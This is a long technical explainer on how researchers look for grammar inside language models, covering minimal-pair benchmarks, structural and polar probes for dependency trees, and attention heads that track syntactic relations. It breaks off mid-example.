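# Finding syntax and meaning inside language models, and why asking the models is not enough

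## What is inside a language model, and what would count as finding grammar there?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the opening of a passage, it computes how likely each word in its vocabulary is to come next, and repeating that step produces new text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Nobody writes rules of grammar into these models. During training, as *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) describes, the model predicts the next word in a stretch of text, and an algorithm compares that prediction with the actual next word. The algorithm then adjusts the model's internal parameters to reduce the error it would make in the same context. The predictions are no better than chance at first, but by the end of training a large model rarely makes a grammatical mistake.

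A model that writes fluent text has not necessarily learned grammar in the linguist's sense. It might instead rely on a huge number of shallower statistical patterns, a possibility that Millière thinks researchers have to take seriously. We would expect fluent text in either case, so linguists and computer scientists have looked inside the models.

### One sentence on its way through a model

Almost all current language models use the transformer, a design from 2017. The sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" can help show how it works. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) used this sentence in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* to explain why choosing a verb form takes more than looking at the neighbouring word.

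The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, splits "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics", but the nine words here are common enough to treat as one token each. The model then gives each token a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector the model computes for a token at a given layer is that token's activation at that layer.

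Layers do not replace the vector. They add to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying model internals, write the update in two steps, here without a rescaling operation that they also leave out:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

The running vector h is called the residual stream. At any depth, it is the token's initial vector plus the outputs that earlier components have added to it, so researchers can try to work out what each component contributed.

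The attention term is a sum over many attention heads. Each head computes three smaller vectors from every token's activation: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, converts the matches into weights that add up to 1, and writes the weighted mixture of the values into the stream at the query's position. GPT-3 has 96 heads in each of 96 layers, 9,216 in all. The MLP, short for multi-layer perceptron, transforms each position separately, so only attention heads move information from one token to another.

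After the last layer, the model converts the vector at each position into a probability for every token that could come next. After "The keys to the cabinet", the probability of "are" therefore comes from the vector at "cabinet". Since "cabinet" is singular, if the model gives "are" a higher probability than "is", some attention heads must have carried information from "keys" to the position of "cabinet", directly or in stages. Much of the search for grammar involves finding out what information those heads carried and in what form.

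BERT, an older model that Google released in 2018, works differently. It predicts a missing word from the words on both sides of it. In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformers and found that BERT alone accounts for 30% of the results.

### Why "keys" and not "cabinet"

An English present-tense verb agrees with the head of its subject, the noun around which the subject phrase is built. In the running sentence, the head is "keys". "To the cabinet" only narrows down which keys are meant, so the verb does not agree with "cabinet", even though the two words are next to each other. Linzen and colleagues call a noun like "cabinet" an agreement attractor because it comes between the head and the verb and has the opposite number from the head. A simple rule such as "agree with the most recent noun" picks the wrong verb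 form whenever the last noun before the verb is an attractor, as it is here.

A dependency tree makes the grammatical relations between words explicit. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define it by three conditions: one word is the root and depends on nothing; every other word depends on exactly one word, its head; and exactly one path leads from the root to each word. Each link is labeled with its grammatical relation.

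In the dependency tree for "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the root is "are". "Keys" attaches to "are" with the label nsubj, for nominal subject, and "table" attaches to "are" as the place where the keys are. The first "the" and "cabinet" attach to "keys", "to" and the second "the" attach to "cabinet", and "on" and the third "the" attach to "table". Eight links join the nine words. "Cabinet" is closer to the verb in word order, at one word away compared with four for "keys", but "keys" is closer in the tree, at one link away compared with two for "cabinet".

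The shape of this tree depends on the annotation scheme, so any claim that a model contains a sentence's tree is relative to a scheme. Universal Dependencies, a community scheme that covers more than 100 languages, attaches forms of "be" to the word that carries the content. In one example from Jurafsky and Martin, "was" depends on "late". By that convention, "table" becomes the root, and both "keys" and "are" attach to it. "Keys" is still the subject and still closer to the verb than "cabinet" is (two links against three), so the point about agreement holds.

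Most sentences do not test whether a model has learned grammar. Linzen and colleagues took about 1.35 million agreement problems from Wikipedia and trained small LSTMs, an older type of network, to predict whether the coming verb was singular or plural. A network that received only the nouns, without the words that would reveal the sentence's structure, was still right about 95% of the time, because the subject usually stands next to its verb. A high average on ordinary text is therefore weak evidence of grammar, and sentences with attractors are a better test. An LSTM trained only to predict the next word did worse than chance on the hardest of these. But in a 2019 test that Millière reports, BERT was nearly perfect on the same task, however many attractors intervened.

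### Syntax and semantics

Syntax concerns how words combine into phrases and sentences. Semantics concerns what the result means, including who did what to whom and which expressions refer to the same thing. "The wheels of the wagon are in the barn" has the same tree as the running sentence but is about something entirely different. One string can also have two trees, as lecture slides from Georgetown University show with "I saw a girl with a telescope". The phrase "with a telescope" can attach to "saw", which makes the telescope the instrument, or to "girl", which means that she has it.

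Readers find Noam Chomsky's 1957 example, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", meaningless but still recognise it as well formed. Researchers have used such sentences as a control. In a 2018 study that Millière describes, Kristina Gulordava and colleagues replaced the content words of test sentences with random words of the same grammatical form, so that a network could not choose the verb by knowing which things tend to do what. The network's accuracy fell only slightly.

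Syntax and meaning cannot always be separated cleanly. "Carlos said that Lori helped himself" is bad because of a structural restriction on what "himself" can refer to, so judging it involves both structure and reference. Graichen and colleagues place such cases at the syntax-semantics interface and distinguish them from formal matters such as agreement.

### Scoring a tree

Researchers evaluate a tree extracted from a model's activations by comparing it with a reference tree, and three scores are common. The undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS) is the share of reference links that also appear in the extracted tree, ignoring direction and label. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) leaves punctuation and the root out of the count, as is usual for the structural probe, a method that recovers distances between words but not which word is the head. The other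 two scores come from the evaluation of ordinary parsers. As 1Cademy's *Evaluation of Dependency Parsers* defines them, the unlabelled attachment score (UAS) is the share of words given the correct head, and the labelled attachment score (LAS) is the share given both the correct head and the correct relation.

Take "The keys open the cabinet" and an imaginary parser that gets some of it wrong:

| Word | Reference head | Parser's head |
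|---|---|---|
| The | keys (det) | keys (det) |
| keys | open (nsubj) | open (obj) |
| open | root | root |
| the | cabinet (det) | open (nsubj) |
| cabinet | open (obj) | the (nmod) |

The reference has four links between words. The parser finds three of them, although it reverses the link between "the" and "cabinet". UUAS ignores direction, so the score is 3/4. UAS counts how many of the five words have the correct head, including "open" as the root. Three do, so the score is 3/5. LAS also requires the correct label, and the parser wrongly labels "keys" as an object, so the score falls to 2/5. The same tree can therefore score 75% on UUAS and 40% on LAS, so a UUAS in one paper is not comparable with a LAS in another.

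A method can get a high UUAS and still miss the link that determines whether the verb is singular or plural. If it extracts the tree of the running sentence correctly except that it joins "are" to "cabinet" instead of "keys", its UUAS is 7/8, or 87.5%. Agarwal and colleagues call a link like the one between "keys" and "are" a critical edge and check for it separately.

### Comparing probabilities instead of asking

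The other side of the problem is to find out whether a model behaves grammatically at all. One could ask it, but an answer would also depend on whether the model has learned what people mean by "grammatical". The standard method avoids the question. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one respect, one acceptable and one not:

The keys to the cabinet are on the table.

The keys to the cabinet is on the table.

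For each sentence the researcher computes the string probability. A next-word model supplies the probability of each token given the ones before it, and the logarithms of these numbers add up to the log probability of the whole:

log P(sentence) = log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ | w₁) + … + log P(w_N | w₁ … w_N−1)

The model passes if it assigns the first sentence a higher probability. The first five words are identical and cancel out, so the result depends on how probable the verb is and how probable "on the table" is after it. Because the words after the verb might determine the result, some researchers compare only the probabilities of "are" and "is" after "The keys to the cabinet".

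*BLiMP*, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), applies the method on a large scale. It has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs each, grouped into 12 phenomena, including agreement ("These casseroles disgust/disgusts Kayla") and quantifiers ("No boy knew fewer than/at most six guys"). A program generated the sentences from linguists' templates and a vocabulary of over 3,000 items. The two sentences in a pair have the same length and differ in at most one item. Human raters chose the better sentence in a sample of pairs. Their majority vote matched the benchmark 96.4% of the time, and individual raters matched it 88.6% of the time.

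Random guessing scores 50%. A model that looks only at sequences of five words scored 61.2% in the original tests, so local word patterns help only a little. GPT-2, a transformer from 2019, scored 81.5%, and Graichen and colleagues report that the best transformers since then match or beat individual humans in most categories.

Full-sentence and verb-only scoring gave Warstadt and colleagues broadly similar totals, though not for every model and phenomenon.

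### Is probability the right thing to measure?

Critics rightly object that a probable sentence is not the same as a grammatical one. GPT-2 gives the grammatical sentence "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people rarely mention several moons. The example comes from *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025), which nevertheless defends minimal pairs.

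In one model, every string comes from a message m that someone wants to express and a process that usually expresses it correctly but makes an error with small probability ε. A grammatical sentence then has a probability of roughly P(m)(1−ε). If there are K possible errors, a version with one particular error has a probability of roughly P(m)(1−ε)ε/K. Dividing the first probability by the second cancels P(m) and leaves K/ε, a large number that does not depend on what the sentence is about. The comparison therefore isolates grammar only when both strings express the same message. Comparing "Cordelia went to the store herself" with "He went to the store herself" is a bad test, because a sentence about "he" is far more likely to begin with.

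The same reasoning predicts that no cut-off in probability will sort unpaired sentences into good and bad. For raw probability, this follows even without the model of errors. Sentences can grow without limit and become less probable as they do, so any ungrammatical string is more probable than infinitely many grammatical ones. Hu and colleagues tested their account on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. On the English benchmarks, GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3-70B gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in about 80% of pairs. When the sentences were pooled, a random grammatical one outscored a random ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, even after corrections for length and word frequency. The scores would overlap like this even if the models had the grammar right, so the overlap is not evidence against them. Evelina Leivada and colleagues had taken this kind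 of overlap as a sign that the models fail to capture grammaticality, since people can judge a sentence on its own.

Complaints about BLiMP itself are harder to answer. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises its templates for producing implausible sentences with little variety of structure. The implausibility matters less, since "Sam ran around some glaciers" is as odd in its bad version as in its good one. The more serious problem is that, with so little variety, a model can pass a whole set by following a narrower regularity than the rule the set is supposed to test. Warstadt and colleagues found an example of this in sentences with "what" and "that". English needs a gap after "what" (the missing object in "Brett knew what many waiters find") and forbids one after "that". The models they tested mostly did well when the bad sentence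 lacked a required gap, but failed when it contained a forbidden one. Testing only the first kind of sentence would have wrongly suggested that the models had learned the rule.

### Four kinds of evidence

Minimal pairs provide behavioural evidence, which is evidence about a model's output. They can show that a model distinguishes "are" from "is" in the right places, including places where shortcuts fail, but not how it does so. Barez and colleagues point out that two models with identical behaviour may carry out quite different computations.

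In decoding, a researcher collects a language model's internal activations and trains a small model, called a probe, to predict some property from them. In the running example, the probe might take the vector at "cabinet" and predict whether the subject is plural. If the probe succeeds, the vector contains that information in a form the probe can extract. This doesn't show that later layers use the information, because a vector with thousands of numbers can hold a good deal that doesn't affect the model's prediction of the next word.

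To test whether a model uses the grammatical information it seems to encode, researchers change its activations. They might run the model on "The key to the cabinet", copy the part of the activation that seems to encode number, and insert it while the model processes "The keys to the cabinet". If the probability of "is" rises and little else changes, the inserted part affects the choice of verb. This is stronger evidence than decoding. But Barez and colleagues warn that changing a behaviour is a much weaker result than identifying the exact mechanism behind it, since other components may contribute to the same choice. Interventions are also less common than decoding, and appeared in only 19% of the studies reviewed by Graichen and colleagues.

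The remaining kind is self-report, a statement that a model makes about its own states, knowledge or processes. If asked why it chose "are", the model would very likely answer that the subject, "keys", is plural. This answer states the English rule correctly, but a model trained on grammar books could produce it regardless of what had happened at the position of "cabinet". The answer would be evidence about the computation only if the model had some access to its own workings that an outside observer of its behaviour lacks. Barez and colleagues list such privileged access among the hypotheses that the field relies on but has not rigorously proven.

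## How is a parse tree read out of a model's activations?

To look for a dependency tree in a model's activations, researchers need a property that vectors and trees share. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) uses distance.

In a tree, the distance between two words is the number of links on the path that joins them. Hewitt's blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* (2019) gives the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", where "chef" is one link from "was" and "store" is four links from it. Joining every pair of words at distance 1 redraws the tree, so the distances determine everything about it except the direction and labels of its links. If the model's vectors for the words lay at matching distances from each other, the same procedure would recover the tree from them.

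### From vectors to a tree

The full vectors are unlikely to lie at exactly these distances, since they also have to hold a lot of information that has nothing to do with the tree. Hewitt and Manning therefore tested a weaker hypothesis: that one linear transformation, the same for every sentence, puts the words at the right distances. They wrote this transformation as a matrix B. If an activation h has m numbers (1,024 in BERT-large), B has m columns and k rows, and Bh is a list of k numbers, each a weighted sum of the original m. The squared distance between words i and j is then

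‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²

Computing it means subtracting one word's vector from the other's, multiplying the difference by B, and summing the squares of the k resulting numbers.

Hewitt and Manning trained only the numbers in B. They ran each language model on sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of Wall Street Journal text with parse trees, and kept the vectors from one layer at a time. The language models themselves stayed unchanged. Where a model split a word into several tokens, they averaged the tokens' vectors. They then adjusted B step by step to make this quantity, the training loss, as small as possible:

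Σ_s (1/n_s²) Σ_i,j | d(w_i, w_j) − ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² |

The outer sum runs over the training sentences and the inner sum over all pairs of words in a sentence. Here d is the tree distance and n_s is the number of words in sentence s. Sentence s has n_s² ordered pairs of words, so without the division by n_s², long sentences would dominate the training.

For a new sentence, the probe gives a squared distance for every pair of words, but hardly any of these will be exactly 1. Hewitt and Manning therefore computed the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. One way to find this tree is Kruskal's algorithm, which *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) used. The algorithm sorts the pairs from nearest to farthest and goes down the list, linking each pair unless its two words are already connected.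 For n words, it stops after n − 1 links.

### Four words in three dimensions

In "The cat chased mice", the root is "chased", "cat" and "mice" attach to it, and "The" attaches to "cat". The tree is the chain The – cat – chased – mice. Suppose B puts "The" at (1,0,0), "cat" at (0,0,0), "chased" at (0,1,0) and "mice" at (0,1,1).

| Pair | Links between them | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| The – cat | 1 | 1² = 1 |
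| cat – chased | 1 | 1² = 1 |
| chased – mice | 1 | 1² = 1 |
| The – chased | 2 | 1² + 1² = 2 |
| cat – mice | 2 | 1² + 1² = 2 |
| The – mice | 3 | 1² + 1² + 1² = 3 |

All six squared distances equal the tree distances because each link is perpendicular to the others. By Pythagoras' theorem, each link on a path adds exactly 1 to the squared distance between the path's ends.

The example also helps explain why the probe uses squared distances. Plain distances would work for a chain, since the words could lie along a line, but they fail when a word has three neighbours in the tree. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", "cabinet" has three: "keys", "to" and "the". Each would have to be at distance 1 from "cabinet" and distance 2 from the other two. Two points can do this only by lying on opposite sides of "cabinet", which leaves no place for the third. Squared distances can fit all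 three if their directions from "cabinet" are perpendicular to each other. Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked better in practice and left the reason as an open question, but this must be at least part of it. Taking square roots afterwards wouldn't change the order of the distances, so the spanning tree would be the same.

Real probes make errors. Suppose a probe places "The" at about (0.86, 0.60, −0.45) instead of (1, 0, 0). Its squared distance is then 1.3 from "cat" and 1.1 from "chased", while the other four distances stay the same. Kruskal's algorithm first joins "cat" to "chased" and "chased" to "mice", both at 1. The next shortest link joins "The" to "chased", at 1.1. That connects the last word, so the algorithm stops before it reaches the link between "The" and "cat". The extracted tree contains two of the three reference links, so UUAS falls to 2/3.

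The training loss and UUAS can rank two probes differently. In the example with the wrong link, the errors are 0.3 and 0.9. The loss counts each pair in both orders, so this sentence contributes 2 × 1.2 / 16 = 0.15. If the probe had instead made all six distances 50% too large, the sentence would contribute 0.625, about four times as much, yet the tree would be perfect because the order of the distances would not have changed. UUAS also doesn't measure how well the probe places words that are far apart in the tree. Hewitt and Manning therefore reported a second score, the Spearman correlation between true and predicted distances, which is 1 when their rank orders match completely.

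### Finding the head of each link

The spanning tree links "The" and "cat" but doesn't show which word depends on the other. To find the direction, Hewitt and Manning trained a separate probe for depth, the number of links between a word and the root. In "The cat chased mice" the depths are 0 for "chased", 1 for "cat" and "mice", and 2 for "The". They trained the probe's matrix B so that the squared length ‖Bh‖² of each transformed vector matches the word's depth. The deeper of two linked words is the dependent, so "The" depends on "cat".

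Distances alone cannot provide this information, because they stay the same when all the points move together. In the coordinates above, "cat" is at the origin, so its squared length is 0, and reading squared lengths as depths would make "cat" the root. Subtracting (0,1,0) from all four points moves "chased" to the origin without changing the distances between the points, and the squared lengths then equal the correct depths.

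### What the probe found in 2019

Hewitt and Manning tested ELMo, a 2018 model built from LSTMs, and two sizes of BERT. They compared these models with several baselines that should not be able to parse.

| Source of the tree | UUAS (%) | Distance correlation | Root correctly identified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 |
| ELMo's word vectors before any context | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 |
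| The same vectors after a random, untrained LSTM layer | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 | 90.1 |

The first row shows that almost half of the links in this treebank join adjacent words, so a score of 50% is not impressive. The untrained layer is a tougher baseline. Its weights are random, so it has learned nothing about how words combine, but it does mix information from each word's surroundings into the word's vector. The probe recovered 59.8% of the links from these vectors. BERT-large's gain of 22.7 points over this baseline is a better measure of what a model learns in training than its 82.5% score alone. However, the baseline uses ELMo's word vectors and a layer of ELMo's size, so it is a better control for ELMo than for BERT.

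Hewitt and Manning also varied k, the number of dimensions that remain after the transformation. Accuracy stopped improving at around 64 or 128 in all three models, whose full vectors have 768 or 1,024 dimensions, so a small part of the space is enough for the probe. An exact fit requires one perpendicular direction for every link. 64 dimensions would therefore be enough for any single sentence of up to 65 words, but it is harder to find one matrix that works for all sentences.

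Hewitt and Manning concede that a deep neural network trained on the same vectors would almost certainly parse more accurately than their probe. They wanted to test the stricter claim that the distance between every pair of words is a property of the vector space that a single matrix can expose. The probe also ignores the direction of links, so some disputes among linguists about which of two linked words is the head don't affect its score. The score still depends on the annotation scheme, because schemes can also differ over which words are linked.

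For agreement, the link between subject and verb matters more than the probe's average score. Hewitt's post shows four sentences in which more and more plural nouns separate a singular subject from its verb. The trees extracted from BERT-large contained mistakes that no ordinary parser would make, such as attaching "the" to a verb, but the subject and verb stayed close together. This largely held even when the verb had the wrong, plural form, which suggests that BERT was not simply matching the verb with a noun of the same number. Hewitt says the four sentences are only an illustration. BERT could also see the verb in these sentences, whereas in an agreement test it would have to choose the verb's form.

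### Rotating and stretching

Several later probes put different constraints on the matrix B. In 2021 Tomasz Limisiewicz and David Mareček introduced an orthogonal version. Any matrix amounts to a rotation (possibly with a reflection), a stretching or shrinking along each axis, and a final rotation. The final rotation doesn't change any distances, so a distance probe can omit it. The orthogonal probe learns the first rotation and the stretching separately. An axis with a stretching factor near zero contributes almost nothing to the distances, so the factors show which of the rotated axes matter for the tree.

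This makes the probe easier to inspect, but its output is still a set of distances, with no labels on the links.

### Why distance is not enough

In both "The cat chases the mouse" and "The mouse chases the cat", "cat" and "mouse" are each one link from "chases" and two links from each other. A probe that reproduced these distances perfectly would therefore not show who chases whom. Adding the depth probe doesn't help, because "chases" is the root of both sentences and both nouns have depth 1. The sentences differ in their labels, with "cat" as the subject in the first and the object in the second.

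Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024) proposed in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* that models encode the labels of syntactic links in the direction from one word to another. Polar coordinates locate a point by its distance and direction. In the polar probe, the distance between two words' transformed vectors shows whether the words are linked, and the direction from one vector to the other shows the type of link and which word is the head.

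A two-dimensional example shows how this separates the two sentences. In the first sentence, "chases" is at (0,0), "cat" is at (−1,0) and "mouse" is at (0,−1). Subtracting the dependent from its head gives (1,0) for the subject link and (0,1) for the object link. In the second sentence, the two nouns swap positions. The squared distances stay the same (1, 1 and 2), but the link to "cat" now points in the object direction.

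To label links in new sentences, the probe needs a typical direction for each relation. Diego-Simón and colleagues combined the transformed vectors of many known links of the same type into one prototype, V_c for type c. They then compared each new link with all the prototypes by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. The prototype with the largest cosine, ignoring its sign, gives the type, and the sign shows which word is the head, so a separate depth probe is no longer necessary. For example, subtracting in the wrong order gives (−1,0) for the subject link. Its cosine with the subject prototype is −1, so it is still labelled a subject link, and the minus sign shows that the head is the other word.

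One matrix has to produce both the distances and the directions, so its training loss has two parts:

L = L_S + λ L_A

L_S is the structural probe's loss, the average gap between tree distances and squared distances. L_A compares links with each other. For two links with vectors s and s′, each the difference between two linked words' activations, it averages

(cos(Bs, Bs′) − 1[same type])²

where 1[same type] is 1 if the two links have the same label and 0 otherwise. L_A is therefore zero when all subject links are parallel, all object links are parallel, and subject links are perpendicular to object links, with the same pattern for every other type. The factor λ sets how much the directions count relative to the distances. Diego-Simón and colleagues set it to 10.

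The two parts of the loss sometimes conflict. In "big red ball", both adjectives attach to "ball" with the same label. L_S pushes "big" and "red" towards a squared distance of 2, since two links separate them. L_A pushes the two links to be parallel, which would put both words on the same line from "ball". If both were also at distance 1, they would land on the same point, and the spanning tree would wrongly join "big" to "red". Training can only find a compromise in such cases. Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026) extended the probe to relations of meaning in *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* and noted a similar limit for relations such as "sibling of", in which one person can have several partners.

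### How well the polar probe recovers labels

Diego-Simón and colleagues trained the 2024 probe on the English Web Treebank, a corpus of blogs, emails, reviews and other web text annotated in Universal Dependencies. They first tested the directions alone using AUC, which here is the chance that a random pair of links with the same label is better aligned than a random pair with different labels. A score of 50% means that direction carries no information about link type. The polar probe scored 95% and the structural probe 74%. A polar probe trained on a language model with random weights scored 50%, so the probe could not produce the directions without a trained model.

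The raw activations, without a probe, scored 80%, higher than the structural probe. Diego-Simón and colleagues think this is because words of the same part of speech already cluster together. If nouns lie in one region and verbs in another, the line from a verb to its object will tend to point the same way in every sentence. Some of the 95% may therefore reflect the parts of speech of the linked words. The structural probe, whose training ignores labels, apparently loses some of that information. But parts of speech cannot explain the whole score, since a subject and an object are often both nouns attached to a verb.

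The labelled attachment score, which requires the correct head and label, is a stricter test. All three models in the main comparison did best at layer 16:

| Model | Year | Context available to each word | Labelled attachment score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 2018 | both sides | 70.2 |
| Llama-2-7B (Meta) | 2023 | left side only | 62.9 |
| Mistral-7B (Mistral AI) | 2023 | left side only | 60.6 |

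In Llama-2-7B, the polar probe's labelled score was around 90% higher, in relative terms, than the structural probe's. Its UUAS was about the same, so adding the angles did not make the distances less accurate. The probe worked best with 128 dimensions, close to what Hewitt and Manning had found for unlabelled trees.

The paper's abstract describes the polar code as increasingly precise in the latest models, but BERT, the oldest model in this table, scores highest. This is probably because BERT's vectors can use the whole sentence. In Llama-2 and Mistral, the vector at "cat" in "The cat chases the mouse" is fixed before the model reaches "chases", so only the vector at "chases" can reflect that "cat" is the verb's subject. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the newer models have learned less grammar.

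Diego-Simón and colleagues also tested whether the geometry of a clause stays the same when the sentence around it becomes more complicated. They compared "The book fascinates my teacher" with "The book that the boy besides the car reads fascinates my teacher", and other pairs like it. When the transformed vectors were plotted in two dimensions, the words of the main clause lay in almost the same places each time. We would expect this if the vectors encode a word's role in the tree more than its position in the string, although a two-dimensional plot of a 128-dimensional space can hide differences. The probe still made some errors on the longer sentences.

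### Scores on newer models

Hewitt and Manning's result could have been a peculiarity of BERT and ELMo. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, repeated the experiment on the Penn Treebank with 64-dimensional probes and five models of different designs. These are the best scores on the development section of the treebank:

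| Model | Context available to each word | UUAS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | both sides | 81.5 |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | both sides | 78.8 |
| GPT-J-6B | left side only | 78.3 |
| GPT-2 | left side only | 77.6 |
| ModernBERT-base | both sides | 76.2 |

All five models score well above the 2019 baselines, so the effect is not specific to BERT. Size seems to matter little, since GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, scores 3 points below the far smaller BERT-base. Access to the context on both sides of a word doesn't guarantee a high score either, since ModernBERT, a recent redesign of BERT, scored lowest.

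As a control, Vigneaux and colleagues probed a model whose developers had shuffled the words of every training sentence. Its best UUAS was 9.3%, far below even the 48.9% that Hewitt and Manning got by linking neighbouring words. Information about which words tend to occur in the same sentence is evidently not enough for the probe to find trees.

They also sampled the residual stream at more points than Hewitt and Manning, who took vectors only at the end of each layer. In BERT-base and GPT-2, the best point was in the eighth of 12 layers, after attention had added its output but before the MLP had. In GPT-J, it came much earlier relative to the model's depth, after 8 of 28 layers.

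A single UUAS hides large differences between grammatical relations, so Vigneaux and colleagues computed the share of links recovered for each label separately. Links within fixed expressions, such as "up to" in "up to 40 cookies", were among the easiest to recover. Links between a main verb and the verb of an adverbial clause, such as "burned" and "forgot" in "the cookies burned because I forgot them", were among the hardest. The probe recovered links between passive verbs and their auxiliaries far more often than these adverbial links, even though the development section has similar numbers of each (286 and 293), so rarity does not explain the difference. The probe did worse on relations when their words stood far apart or when many dissimilar words could serve as the head, and these probes have a general bias towards linking nearby words.

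In *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, Chen and Chin (2026) trained structural probes on 13 models closer to those in use today. The models came from the Gemma-3, Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen families and had between 1 and 27 billion parameters. The best UUAS for each model fell between 56% and 67%, and the best distance correlation between 0.65 and 0.76. These UUAS scores are not directly comparable with the 82.5% from 2019, because Chen and Chin used the English Web Treebank, which has a different kind of text and different rules for drawing trees, and because their models all use only the context to the left of each word.

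Their main experiment used the probe as a measuring instrument. They built 1,000 sets of three questions like these:

What did she see him eat?

What did she expect him to eat?

What did she think he ate?

In Universal Dependencies, a single link joins the pronoun to the verb in "him eat", "him to eat" and "he ate", so a probe that reproduced its training target perfectly would give the same distance for all three. In all 13 models, and at most layers, the distance was longer for "him to eat" than for "him eat", and shorter for "he ate". The extra word "to" could explain the longer distance but not the shorter one, because the pronoun and verb are neighbours in both "him eat" and "he ate".

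Chen and Chin suggest that the vectors reflect phases, which are stretches of a sentence that Chomsky's more recent theory treats as completed units. A simpler explanation is possible, because only "he ate" combines a subject pronoun with a past-tense verb, and that relation might draw the two vectors together. To separate the explanations, they kept the words of the question the same but replaced the activation at the main verb, for example using the one for "think" instead of the one for "expect". In 10 of the 13 models, the distance between pronoun and verb then moved as the phase account predicts, for replacements in both directions. In the other three, it moved the opposite way for replacements in one direction, and Chen and Chin have no explanation for this. The distances do seem to reflect more grammar than the trees used to train the probe, though I would not call this proof of phases.

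Chen and Chin could find the extra structure only because they had a linguistic theory to guide their search. The structural and polar probes both learn from trees that people have already drawn, which Diego-Simón and colleagues list as a limitation of their method. A probe that didn't need such trees might find structure that no linguist had thought to annotate.

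## How can grammatical relations be found without training on parse trees?

A transformer's attention weights link words to one another. If one attention head reliably linked objects to their verbs, researchers could read that relation from its weights without fitting parameters such as the structural probe's matrix B. They would still need annotated sentences to find that head.

### Attention heads that follow one relation

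Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, treated each of BERT-base's 144 attention heads as a ready-made classifier. For each word, the classifier's answer is the other word with the largest attention weight. Suppose one head's weights at "mice" in "The cat chased mice" are 0.7 for "chased" and 0.1 each for "The", "cat" and "mice" itself. The answer is "chased", which is correct if we are looking for the verb that "mice" depends on.

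Clark and colleagues ran BERT on the Penn Treebank. For each grammatical relation, they counted how often each attention head's prediction matched the annotated link. As a baseline, they used the best fixed-position rule, such as "choose the word two places to the left".

| Relation | Best attention head (%) | Best fixed position (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner ("the" to "cat") | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object ("mice" to "chased") | 86.8 | 40.0 |
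| Passive auxiliary ("was" to "eaten") | 82.5 | 40.5 |
| Possessive ("its" to "plant") | 80.5 | 47.7 |
| Object of a preposition ("table" to "on") | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Noun modifying a noun ("kitchen" to "table") | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| Subject ("cat" to "chased") | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| All relations together | 34.5 | 26.3 |

The result for direct objects is impressive because position alone is a poor guide to them. The result for subjects, which matter most for agreement, is much less clear. No single attention head parses whole sentences well, so any information about the full tree must be spread over many heads. When Clark and colleagues trained a probe on the attention weights of all 144 heads together with standard word vectors, it reached a UAS of 77%, compared with 30% when most of BERT's weights were random. But this probe, like the structural probe, was trained on annotated trees.

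Other researchers have repeatedly found similar attention heads in both translation models and language models, according to the overview *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* (2025). In the overview's example from BERT, most of the attention weight from the possessive "its" goes to "plant", although five tokens separate the two words.

### Why a large weight may not matter

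A large attention weight does not show what information moves from one word to another, or whether later layers use it. In layers 6 to 10 of BERT, for example, more than half of the attention goes to a separator token that marks the end of a text. Clark and colleagues estimated that changing these weights would hardly change BERT's output. They suspect that a head attends to the separator when its usual relation is absent. In the direct-object head, for instance, most words that are not nouns attend to the separator.

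Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace found in 2019 that one can often change attention weights substantially without changing a model's prediction. Clark and colleagues reply that they wanted to know what BERT had learned, not to explain particular predictions. This is a reasonable defence, but it gives up the claim that BERT uses its attention heads to process grammar.

Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, tested that claim on the smallest version of GPT-2. Earlier work had identified four attention heads that tend to link verbs to their subjects. In sentences such as "The woman by the window is", Timkey and Linzen forced all four heads to put all their attention from "is" on "window". If the model relied on these heads to find the subject, it should then assign a higher probability to "dusty" than to "amused" as the next word.

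They scored the preference against two shorter sentences. Suppose that, in a choice between only these two words, "amused" has a probability of 0.9 after "The woman is" and 0.1 after "The window is". If its probability after the full sentence is 0.7, the score is

(0.7 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75

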